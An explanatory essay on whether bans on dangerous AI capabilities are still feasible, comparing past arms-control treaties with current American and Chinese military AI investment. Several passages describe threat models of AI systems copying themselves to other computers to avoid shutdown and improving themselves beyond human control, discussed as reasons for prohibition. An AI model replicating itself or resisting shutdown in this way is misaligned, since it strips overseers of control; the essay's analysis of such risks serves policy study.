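# Is it too late to ban dangerous AI capabilities before governments and companies invest in them?

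## Why a ban is thought to be easier before anyone invests

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to ban the most dangerous AI capabilities now, before any military or company depends on them. Critics answer that it is too late, because militaries have already included AI in their plans and companies are spending enormous sums on it. Both sides start from the observation that states are more willing to forgo a weapon they do not yet own.

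Campaigners against particular weapons have worked for years from the idea that a ban is easier before anyone invests. In 1995 countries agreed on a pre-emptive ban on blinding laser weapons. Human Rights Watch, in *Ramp Up Action to Ban Killer Robots* (2015), cited that ban as a model for one on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Advocates of AI prohibitions have since applied the same reasoning to abilities that an AI system might have regardless of its intended purpose.

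One such capability is autonomous self-replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help or approval. A system that can do this is hard to switch off, since shutting down one machine leaves the copies running. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI systems should not be able to replicate or upgrade themselves unless people explicitly approve and help, and that this also applies to building new systems at least as capable as themselves.

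That last clause covers automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems with little or no human direction. Many writers call the result recursive self-improvement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the worry as a feedback loop in which AI systems take over the research and produce more capable AI systems, leading within months or a few years to something far beyond human ability. It cites independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

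The loop would end in superintelligence, AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, define it more strictly as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their draft treaty would halt progress well short of that, before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, because they expect events to move too fast to control once such a system exists.

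### What a capability ban forbids

A narrow capability ban prohibits one specified thing an AI system can do and leaves other AI development lawful. Arms negotiators are more used to banning objects, or objects made for a particular purpose. The treaty on blinding lasers, for instance, forbids only laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness and does not limit a laser's power.

Governments can also ban a use of AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives mass surveillance as an example. Under such a ban, nobody would be allowed to use a system to watch a public square, even if the system were able to do it. The European Union's AI Act similarly bans social scoring without requiring any company to dismantle a model.

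A capability ban applies earlier, to the people who build the system. A laboratory breaks it by training a model that can do the forbidden thing, even if no user ever asks for it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal that civil society groups launched at the United Nations in September 2025, includes such a ban among its examples of red lines, which are limits on AI behaviour or use that their proponents want nobody ever to cross. The Call lists self-replication under AI "behaviours", but its wording would forbid both developing and deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization. The organisers do not endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

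Timing matters more for a ban on a capability than for a ban on a use. A parliament can outlaw social scoring after the software is on sale, but once a model can copy itself, enforcing a ban on that capability requires finding the model and deleting or disabling it.

Some capabilities are also easier to write into a law than others. The OECD post contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions and outcomes, with "power-seeking". For the latter, a regulator would have to decide whether a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power counts. Superintelligence looks like one of the harder capabilities to write into a law, since no single act marks its arrival.

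### The argument that it is too late

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) list weapons that states agreed to ban in advance, including biological weapons and nuclear weapons in space. They then write that a ban "may be easier, in some cases" before armed forces adopt the weapon, because a military that has never fielded it does not rely on it for defence.

They also see drawbacks in acting early. Governments that do not yet know what a technology is worth tend to keep open the option of developing it, and those drafting a ban have to guess how the technology will develop. The pre-1914 ban on poison gas covered only gas from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without technically violating it.

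Campaigners have made this argument more boldly. In November 2012 Steve Goose, then director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, said in a Human Rights Watch release (2012) that countries would be harder to persuade to give up killer robots as they invested more in them. Goose (2012) explained why in an article a day later, saying that money flows into research and development, and that with more investment the weapons become part of plans and doctrine for future fighting. In April 2013, at the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2013) quoted him as saying that investment, technological momentum and new doctrine would make such weapons "impossible to stop".

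Take Goose at his word, let a decade of spending go by, and his warning turns into an argument against anyone who still wants an early ban:

1. Bans are feasible mainly before militaries and companies have invested in the technology.
2. Militaries and companies have invested heavily in AI.
3. So the time for early bans on AI has passed.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about spending itself. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are putting exponentially increasing resources into AI because it amplifies a state's power.

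The opening premise is shakier and describes a tendency at most. It changes "easier, in some cases" to "feasible mainly", and it replaces reliance with investment, although a ministry can pay for research for years without relying on the result for its defence. Chemical weapons also fit the premise poorly. States had built and stockpiled them on a huge scale, yet the *Global Call* points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes.

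The main reply, though, is that the premise about spending concerns AI in general, while the proposed bans concern particular capabilities. An army that relies on software to sort drone footage does not therefore rely on software that copies itself to other people's computers, and a bank that uses a chatbot would not lose it if governments outlawed superintelligence. Scher and colleagues base their draft on this distinction and say the draft would preserve access to current, safe applications. If the distinction holds, the relevant question is how much anyone has invested in self-replication, automated AI research or superintelligence, rather than how much has been spent on AI in total.

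Critics reply, with good reason, that AI is a general-purpose technology and the same work may lead to all of these capabilities at once. Dodge and Hochberg observe that a single model can do a lawyer's drafting, compose fraudulent emails and help to design proteins, all within a day, with no change that an inspector could see. Lamberth and Scharre, who are much more supportive of arms control, agree that large general-purpose models have security-relevant capabilities by default. On this view, ordinary spending on AI also funds the dangerous capabilities, so nobody needs a separate budget for them.

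The strength of this counter-reply depends on the capability. It is strong for superintelligence because, as Scher and colleagues note, many AI laboratories openly aim to build systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, so money is going to what advocates want to ban. It is nearly as strong for automated AI research, because a model that programs well is close to being able to program the next model, and the *Global Call* itself expects better coding to speed up AI progress.

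Self-replication is different because ordinary investment may well produce it. An AI agent that can rent a server and install software for a customer probably has much of the skill it needs to do the same for itself. That doesn't mean any customer or general wants a system that does so without permission, and a government that neither wants the ability nor depends on it would have little reason to refuse to give it up.

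Lamberth and Scharre give another reason not to treat the counter-reply as decisive. A century ago, states regulated particular military products of general-purpose industry, such as submarines and exploding bullets, without trying to ban the engine or chemistry. Several of those rules failed, but Lamberth and Scharre attribute the failures to how the weapons worked in war, not to an inability to define a submarine. It is less clear whether anyone can distinguish one AI capability from others as cleanly, because the difference may lie entirely in software.

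### Three deadlines

Writers who say that time is running out do not all have the same clock in mind.

The argument above concerns the **pre-investment window**, the period before militaries or companies have money, forces, plans or revenue that depend on a capability. A ban is still possible after this window closes, but it becomes politically harder because somebody with influence stands to lose from it.

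A second deadline is the moment **the capability exists**. The IDAIS signatories were concerned with this deadline when they asked for working tests of their red lines before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them. For superintelligence the deadline may be absolute, because nobody would be able to enforce a treaty signed afterwards. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a guest commentary published by the defence institute RUSI, that humans would have no means of controlling such a system if someone built it tomorrow.

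The last deadline falls when **monitoring becomes impossible**. Most schemes for checking compliance depend on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. But better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year according to estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (2026). A hundredfold fall would take a little over four years at the low estimate and less than fourteen months at the high one. If a single consumer graphics chip ever became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, counting chips in data centres would be of little use to inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that much of the danger may come from further training of finished models, or from running them, and a cap on large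 training runs would not restrict either.

Even after countries agree to a ban, it might become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats in secret can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In the paper's worked example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they suggest that the terms of a ban affect how long it can last as well as whether anyone signs it.

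The deadlines for a ban can pass in any order. Superintelligence has already attracted investment, though it does not yet exist. Self-replication could instead emerge as a by-product of general skill before any military or company has a use for it. The *Global Call* cites a median expert forecast of 2027 for AI able to replicate and spread on the internet. For AI in nuclear command and control, outside monitoring may never have been possible, since Lamberth and Scharre say a rival probably could not observe whether a state was keeping to a restriction. Even so, the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

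Evidence that governments and companies have already invested in a dangerous AI capability bears on the politics of banning it. Establishing whether the capability exists, or whether inspectors could detect a breach, requires separate evidence.

### Who holds which view

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether, for reasons that don't depend on timing and would also have applied in 2012. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American law holds the United States to its word, and they think verification between adversaries is close to impossible. They want the United States to move as fast as it can and deny advanced chips and manufacturing tools to its rivals. This plan is time-limited, because independent estimates they cite put the half-life of the West's control over those supplies at five to ten years.

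Browne thinks there is still time, and wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. His main argument is that no state has an interest in *anyone* building a technology that nobody can control, however much that state has spent on AI. This fits Lamberth and Scharre's finding that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. But the argument depends on governments believing that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, and a government that expects to control it will see it as valuable. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their treaty would work technically if states adopted it then, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

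The *Global Call* asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, arguing that waiting would leave less room for action, "both technically and politically". That deadline now looks out of reach. In September 2026, two of the groups behind the Call joined AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it is safe and to open negotiations immediately. Two months later, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on managing AI risk. His co-host, Barbados's prime minister Mia Mottley, said the horse had already bolted, but took this as a reason for governments to legislate. Talks on autonomous weapons have gone no faster. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks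 on AI killer robots* (2026) that on 21 November states extended the talks by two years without committing to binding limits.

Lamberth and Scharre take a middle position. They consider a ban on all military AI unworkable and warn that applications may become harder to regulate once forces have adopted them. But they think states could still prohibit some uses if the line were clear and others could check compliance. Sometimes the ban would have to be broader than the use people fear. They suggest that a government worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones might do better to seek a ban on all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI, because an inspector can see a drone's size but not its software.

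## Which kinds of investment have made past bans harder

A research grant, a rifle in a soldier's hands and a defence plan that would fail without the rifle are all investments, but the owner would lose something different under a ban in each case. These differences are missing from the argument that it is too late for a ban. Past weapons treaties give some idea of which of these losses have stopped governments from agreeing to one.

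### Five stages of commitment

Governments and companies commit to a capability in five stages: research, a prototype, a deployed system, reliance on it in war plans or business, and an organised group that will fight to keep it.

Research into a weapon gives other states more reason to distrust a government's promise not to build it. Engineers who have worked out how to build the weapon still know how after the promise is made, and they could secretly resume the work from where it stopped. But research hardly makes a government more reluctant to sign a ban, because nobody's safety depends on a weapon that hasn't been built.

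A prototype shows whether a technology works. A successful test can make a ban harder because generals then know what they would be giving up, but a poor one may end the project without any treaty. A working prototype also shortens the time a violator would need to reach production.

A weapon is harder to ban once an army has fielded it, because some of its soldiers then depend on it for protection. The state would also have to destroy its stocks and believe that its enemy had done the same.

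A weapon is harder to give up when a military relies on it than when it merely owns it. Planners who count on minefields to slow an invasion may post fewer troops to the border, so giving up the mines means finding and paying for more troops and rewriting the plan. A company relies on a product in the same way when its revenue, or its customers' daily work, depends on it.

The constituency consists of the officers, employees, contractors, investors and local politicians whose income or careers depend on the capability. A firm with a single development contract already has a reason to lobby, so the constituency can form early and the stages do not always occur in order.

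Scholars who compare past treaties put most weight on the later stages. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by Lamberth and Scharre for the think tank CNAS, summarises earlier sets of criteria from the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts found that weapons already "integrated into States' military operations" tend to resist regulation, which corresponds to the fielding and reliance stages. Neither his six criteria nor Crootof's eight include research spending.

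Lamberth and Scharre distinguish between whether a ban is desirable and whether it is feasible. Desirability depends on how governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, meaning cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects or a tendency to destabilise. Feasibility depends on whether the ban draws a clear line, whether states are able to comply, whether they can check on each other, and how many of them have to agree. Investment makes a ban harder mainly by raising the weapon's military value. It can also make a ban less feasible, because once many countries have acquired a weapon, many have to agree to ban it.

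### Money already spent

Money that a government has already spent is gone whether or not it signs a ban, so the spending is not in itself a reason to refuse. For example, the US Army had spent $23 million on the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a laser that clipped onto a rifle, when the Pentagon cancelled it in October 1995. The Army was due to spend $17 million more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. The remaining question was whether the weapon would be worth that $17 million and then the cost of buying it in quantity. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) put the whole programme at $275 million for about 2,500 units.

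Past spending can make it more worthwhile to continue because of what it bought. Finishing a half-built factory costs less than building a new one, and an experienced team will reach the next result sooner. A ban takes away that future benefit, and a government or an investor has good reason to resist that loss. The loss is small if the money bought something that few people want.

The Pentagon ended the LCMS even though its latest contract was only six weeks old. In other cases, officials may still continue a failing project to avoid admitting waste.

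A weapon can also be hard to ban when armies spend little on it. Anti-personnel mines cost a few dollars each, but armies that planned to defend long borders with mines have been among the hardest to persuade to give them up.

### Early bans and late bans

Lamberth and Scharre list several successful pre-emptive bans, including those on nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed, and on using the environment as a weapon. In treaties of 1967 and 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to base nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed. Neither country depended on such weapons. Both already had nuclear missiles in silos and submarines, so a warhead on the ocean floor would have added little to what they could do.

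The United States had used environmental modification in war before the 1977 convention against it, though no country depended on the technique for its defence. American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail for several years, until 1972, to lengthen the rainy season and wash out supply routes.

Lamberth and Scharre's inclusion of biological weapons is generous, because the 1972 convention is hard to call an early ban and not every state complied with it. Several states had worked on such weapons before the convention, and for some two decades after signing it, the Soviet Union secretly continued a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

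The 1899 ban on gas projectiles failed even though it came before any army relied on gas or knew what it would be worth in battle. By 1915 Germany was looking for a weapon that would break the deadlock on the Western Front, and French experiments with tear-gas grenades may have encouraged it to try gas. At Ypres it released the gas from canisters, which the ban on projectiles did not cover. A better-drafted ban might not have held either, because the signatories had given up gas without knowing its value, and Germany came to think that it might win the war.

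Aerial bombardment followed a similar course. The Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited attacks on "undefended" cities when aircraft had barely entered military service, and its drafters did not foresee how weak air defences would be against bombers. Drafters of early bans have also made the opposite mistake, banning things that proved less objectionable than they feared. The 1899 Hague conference outlawed expanding bullets, which police forces now use widely because they are less likely to pass through a person and hit a bystander. A commentary on the website Just Security makes the same criticism of the ban on blinding lasers, noting that advances in treating blindness are weakening the Red Cross's argument that no device can replace lost sight.

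Most of the world's governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after armies had used both for decades and built plans around them. Lamberth and Scharre consider both bans successful, partly because they allow no exceptions. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and Crootof, quoted by CNAS, thinks it is difficult to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon don't join it. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. An invasion had seemed remote when they gave up mines, but it no longer did, so they wanted the weapons back.

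The chemical weapons ban is the best example of a late ban that has mostly held, despite violations. Other late agreements failed. Rules that required submarines to surface and warn merchant ships before sinking them exposed the submarines to attack by even lightly armed ships, and navies abandoned the rules in wartime. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed weapons that both superpowers had deployed, but it collapsed in 2019.

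| When states agreed | Held, wholly or mostly | Evaded, broken or abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Before militaries relied on the weapon | Nuclear weapons in orbit; nuclear weapons on the seabed; environmental modification; blinding lasers | Gas projectiles (1899); bombing of undefended cities (1907) |
| After militaries relied on the weapon | Chemical weapons; mines and cluster munitions, among most states that joined | Submarine attacks without warning; intermediate-range missiles, after three decades |

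Early bans did slightly better, but reclassifying one or two entries would erase the difference, and several of the classifications are disputable. The table also leaves out every weapon that states never agreed to ban, and governments presumably sign the bans that require them to give up the least. The cases aren't independent either. Lamberth and Scharre think the mine treaty probably made the cluster-munitions treaty possible, so counting the two separately would overstate the evidence for late bans. The cases show that an early ban can fail and a late one can work, but we can't use them to estimate the probability of success at each stage, especially for a technology as unlike these weapons as AI.

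### How far blinding lasers had got by 1995

When states adopted the blinding-laser protocol, several of them had been developing such weapons for at least twenty years. Human Rights Watch's 1995 report, published weeks before the negotiations in Vienna, names eight countries with reported laser-weapon programmes. The American effort alone had cost more than $400 million by some estimates. The United States had built prototypes of at least five weapons, and the Army sent two, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War but did not use them.

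China was already selling a blinding laser weapon. Early in 1995 the arms maker Norinco showed its ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser weighing almost 73 pounds, at arms fairs in Manila and Abu Dhabi. The company's fact sheet listed injuring enemy eyes as a major application and gave a range of two to three kilometres against the naked eye. Someone looking through a magnifying sight would be at risk from further away, because the lenses concentrate the beam.

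The American government opposed a ban on blinding lasers until very late. Army lawyers had concluded that blinding soldiers with lasers was lawful, and in January 1995 the State Department's delegate said a protocol was not advisable. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) describes the events that followed. Human Rights Watch publicised ten American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry in July. On 31 August the Army awarded a contract for the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which Human Rights Watch describes as an order for fifty prototypes and a first step towards full-scale production. The next day Perry announced a policy against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS on 12 October, and the conference formally adopted the protocol on 13 October.

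People involved disagreed about why the weapon was dropped. The Pentagon's spokesman said that it had little value and that its backpack was so heavy that the soldier could carry nothing else. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, Army manager John Gresham blamed the public stigma of laser weapons and insisted that the LCMS was never meant for use against people. Both had an interest in their explanations, since a department giving way to protesters would want to play down what it had lost, and a manager would rather blame protesters than his own project.

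The evidence of low value is stronger, because much of it predates the cancellation. Human Rights Watch interviewed people deeply involved in the programmes and concluded that lasers would add little on a battlefield full of long-range guided weapons. A gunner could not easily tell whether he had hit anything, and smoke and dust weakened the beam. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban and had reason to play down the weapon's value, but the Army had reached a similar view of an earlier model when no treaty was in prospect. NZPA-AP's 1984 news report *Blinding-ray cancelled* says the Army dropped a close-combat laser called C-CLAW, apparently because it ranked too low among research projects.

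Stigma probably mattered too, since the weapon's low value alone had not stopped the Army from ordering it in August. Public pressure met less resistance because few senior officers would defend the weapon.

The American laser weapons programme had plenty of research, several prototypes and a small constituency of contractors and enthusiasts, who met at an annual conference on battlefield lasers. But the military did not yet rely on the weapons, and in July 1995 the Army acknowledged that it had not yet developed specific tactics and doctrine for them. Neither working prototypes nor two decades of research funding had made it too late for a ban.

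The negotiators also limited what governments had to give up by writing a narrow ban. The protocol covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. It exempts incidental injuries, including those from lasers aimed at optical equipment. The United States insisted on that exemption with British support, over objections from Germany and humanitarian groups. The protocol therefore gives little protection to a soldier looking through binoculars. The Army could keep using lasers to guide weapons and measure distances, and it kept some funding for the part of the LCMS that detects targets.

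Compliance with the ban on blinding lasers has been good, though less clear than campaigners suggest. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) says that nobody has ever produced the weapons or used them in armed conflict. But according to The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns*, Norinco made 22 ZM-87 laser weapons and apparently sold several abroad. The article also describes two incidents in which people suspected a ZM-87. One involved a Canadian helicopter in 1997, though investigators never confirmed that the suspected ship carried a laser. The other involved American helicopters near the Korean border in 2003.

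In December 2015 a Chinese military newspaper wrote of the country's "home-made blinding laser weapons". LaserPointerSafety's *China: Military is equipped with blinding laser weapons* describes this as an apparent violation of the protocol. The National Interest covers the two models pictured there and says that Chinese makers carefully describe such lasers as causing temporary blindness. The American and Chinese militaries both interpret the protocol as allowing lasers that blind temporarily. None of these reports establishes that a state has deliberately and permanently blinded enemy soldiers with a laser since 1995.

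### Crootof's objection to the precedent

Human Rights Watch wanted states to ban autonomous weapon systems as they had banned permanently blinding lasers. Crootof replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that the two have little in common. She combined her criteria with Watts's into a list of twelve conditions that favour a ban. For instance, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective, something else can do its job, armed forces have not integrated it, and others can identify violations.

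Blinding lasers meet many of the conditions. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and they could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily or to aim. In her assessment, autonomous weapons meet only one condition, the engagement of civil society. States were already developing and using these weapons, which can react faster than a person, and a violation would be hard to detect because autonomy can't be seen from outside. In a longer article, *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), she adds that nobody had yet offered a coherent legal definition of autonomy in weapons.

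Human Rights Watch had already conceded that blinding lasers would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare, whereas autonomous weapons might revolutionise it, and argued that this made a ban more pressing. Crootof replies that the group never asked how this difference would affect states' willingness to give up the weapons. She is right, because a greater danger makes a ban more desirable for humanity but does not make generals more willing to accept it.

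Her list also shows that little of the difficulty comes from investment. Only one of the twelve conditions concerns whether armed forces have already adopted the weapon. Most of the others would have counted against a ban on autonomous weapons even if nobody had invested in the weapons. The delays in the autonomous-weapons talks are therefore weak evidence that investment makes it too late for a ban.

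Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument on whether a ban hampers useful technology. In 1995, states worried that banning blinding laser weapons would restrict useful lasers, and Japan, Italy and the European Union asked for assurances. Twenty years later, armies were still guiding weapons with lasers and surgeons were routinely using them to correct eyesight. Useful AI may be harder to protect than useful lasers were, because a general model's abilities are harder to judge than a weapon's purpose.

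### Timing or military value

The laser case fits two explanations equally well: that early bans succeed, or that states give up weapons they do not much want and so tend not to have fielded. If the second explanation is right, acting early brings little benefit in itself.

CNAS calls military value the most important influence on whether states want arms control, and says that Watts and Crootof agree about its weight. Governments have largely given up chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, although nuclear weapons are more horrible. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet its troops were already carrying, after reports that British and French soldiers were torturing and killing men found with it. Germany did this without a treaty because the bayonet was easy to replace and dangerous to carry.

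The history of the laser ban is evidence that less investment does not always make agreement easier. Arkin writes that Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. Far less money had gone into the weapons by then. Sweden tried again in 1988, but that attempt "met with no success", according to a US Army legal memorandum in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Countries agreed to the ban in 1995, after prototypes had been built, weapons had been sent to the Gulf and the first sales brochures had appeared.

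By 1995 the Cold War was over, the Red Cross had gathered medical and military evidence at four expert meetings, and the ZM-87 had shown that other countries would soon have blinding lasers too. A little investment may have helped the ban in this case by making the threat concrete. Participants at a 1991 ICRC meeting estimated that developed countries would be the only ones with these weapons for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this reasoning helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everyone did. In a negotiation, the relevant value of a weapon is its value once the enemy also has it, which can be much less than its value to a sole owner.

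CNAS, however, considers it too simple to say that states ban only useless weapons. Even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict breathing, vision and aim. Yet most states have refrained from using gas, partly from revulsion and partly from fear of retaliation in kind.

Separating the effect of a ban's timing from the effect of a weapon's value requires cases in which the two favor opposite outcomes. The best evidence for timing would be a weapon that rival powers expected to be decisive, but that all of them gave up before any had fielded it and continued to forgo in a major war. No case in the table qualifies. Nuclear weapons in orbit were unfielded but largely redundant, and the value of gas was unknown in 1899. A nearly useless weapon that states refused to ban only because they had already bought it in bulk would also be evidence for timing. The German bayonet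 is evidence against timing, though it is one minor item and far easier to replace than a fleet.

The two explanations also overlap, because investment can create military value. Armies train with a weapon, buy equipment that works with it and stop maintaining the alternatives. After ten years, even a modestly useful weapon may be hard to do without. An early ban would have prevented that dependence, so timing can matter even if governments decide based on military value. But the dependence develops as armies field the weapon and come to rely on it, so research spending alone does not create it.

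The cases suggest that a ban becomes harder as governments come to rely on a capability that they value and cannot easily replace. This narrower claim should replace the premise that bans are feasible mainly before anyone has invested. Research budgets are a sign that such reliance may develop, and a prototype is a stronger sign. Even without reliance, the expected value of a capability can make a ban harder, as Germany's use of gas suggests. A critic can therefore accept that nobody depends on a capability and still argue that a government will refuse a ban because it expects a decisive advantage.

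### What inspection gives away

Commitment also makes a ban harder to check. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who say the openness that assures one side of the other's compliance may also reveal weaknesses the first side could exploit in an arms race or a war.

Two rivals can agree to ban a weapon only if some level of inspection would catch cheating without revealing too many military secrets. Suppose they want to ban a type of missile. To prove that a base holds none, the host has to let foreign officers inside, where they may learn the locations of its permitted missiles, how well its shelters would survive an attack, and how many launchers are out of order. If the host keeps the officers out, it protects those secrets, but its rival can't tell whether it is hiding banned missiles. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both needs,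 and the ban fails even though both governments would prefer it to an arms race.

Acting early can ease this problem. Before anyone has fielded a weapon, inspectors have no bases full of it to visit and no war plans to infer. Once forces rely on it, inspectors most need to see the sites whose weaknesses the host most wants to hide. Early bans therefore have an advantage even when the weapon is useful. The advantage shrinks if the banned item would sit inside permitted equipment that is itself secret.

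Many past agreements avoided the trade-off by doing without inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union used their own intelligence to check compliance with their first strategic arms treaties, without sending inspectors into each other's bases. Members of the mine and cluster-munitions treaties face no formal inspections and only have to be open about destroying their stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system either, and the Soviet Union secretly kept developing biological weapons after joining it.

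Software is harder to monitor from a distance than a missile silo. Lamberth and Scharre list intrusive inspection as one way to verify limits on military AI, but an inspector who read a weapon's code to check compliance with a ban could also learn how the weapon finds its targets and how to fool it. Their other suggestions, such as limiting a weapon's size or payload or restricting computing hardware, would expose less sensitive information, but inspectors would also learn less about what the software can do.

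## What the American and Chinese militaries have committed to AI

In 2012 Goose warned that spending on killer robots would lead to plans and doctrine for future fighting, and much of that has happened with military AI. The United States uses AI software in its operations and wants a four-star command for autonomous weapons, and China has made AI part of its official view of future war. Both would lose a good deal if governments banned all military AI, but their losses under a narrow ban on particular capabilities would depend on what their money and doctrine are for.

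### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained software on labelled images to pick out vehicles, buildings and people, and analysts then judged what the objects meant. By the end of that year American forces were using an early version against Islamic State. Google supplied some of the technology. After thousands of its employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew the contract, and other companies took over the work.

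Maven has since grown from a labelling tool into software for running operations. The data company Palantir makes Maven's main product, Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, satellite images and other reports on a single map. Staff officers can use it to find a possible target, match it with a weapon and pass the proposal to a commander.

In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the spending ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, though actual spending could be much lower. In the same month Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose intelligence agency then ran much of the project, said Maven had more than 20,000 active users. NATO bought its own version that spring. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", a status that gives a project a regular place in the defence budget.

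Maven has gone further through the stages of commitment than any other American programme. Headquarters rely on it to plan and fight, and Palantir and thousands of trained users form a constituency for it. A ban on AI that identifies targets would therefore come late, but a ban on self-replication or automated AI research would let Maven's users keep it.

### From Replicator to a $54 billion request

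The Pentagon launched Replicator in August 2023 to field thousands of "attritable" drones (cheap enough to lose) within two years, mainly for a possible war in the Pacific. Despite its name, the initiative had nothing to do with self-replicating AI. Task & Purpose reported that the Pentagon asked for $500 million for it in fiscal 2025. Unreliable hardware and supply bottlenecks delayed early deliveries, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*.

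In 2025 the Trump administration set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which absorbed Replicator. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and in April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to raise that about 240-fold for fiscal 2027. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, described the group as a "pathfinder" that tests drones and control software alongside the companies making them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). At a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator said the group would lead work on larger one-way attack drones, while an effort called Drone Dominance focused on small ones.

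Some reports put the Pentagon's request at $54.6 billion, and others put it at $53.6 billion because they leave out $1 billion in discretionary funding, which Congress grants through its annual spending bills. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, lists the other $53.6 billion as mandatory funding. The Pentagon wanted Congress to provide the mandatory part through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority.

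On 14 October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an Army conference that he wanted roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion. If so, the Pentagon was seeking more than $100 billion in total.

Hegseth's $50 billion is almost certainly a rounded figure for the $53.6 billion already requested, so adding the two would count the money twice. The Congressional Research Service lists the $53.6 billion as mandatory funding, which means it was to come from reconciliation from the start. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, requested $350 billion in mandatory funding altogether, which its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls "an integral part" of the department's 2027 total. MeriTalk's *Hegseth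 Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that Hegseth's $50 billion is part of the same $350 billion.

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of it. A stopgap law kept military funding at 2026 levels until 11 December and barred new programmes and faster production, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both armed services committees and the House appropriators had backed the $1 billion, which alone would be more than four times the group's 2026 funding, but the Senate committee also wanted to restrict the group's funds until the Pentagon delivered reports it owed.

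The other $53.6 billion is much less likely to be approved. The Pentagon had reason to seek it through reconciliation, which provided about $152 billion in 2025. But in July 2026 the House approved a plan that allowed only $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, largely to replace munitions and pay for current wars. Democrats then won both chambers in November. A month later the $350 billion reconciliation bill appeared unable to pass, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*.

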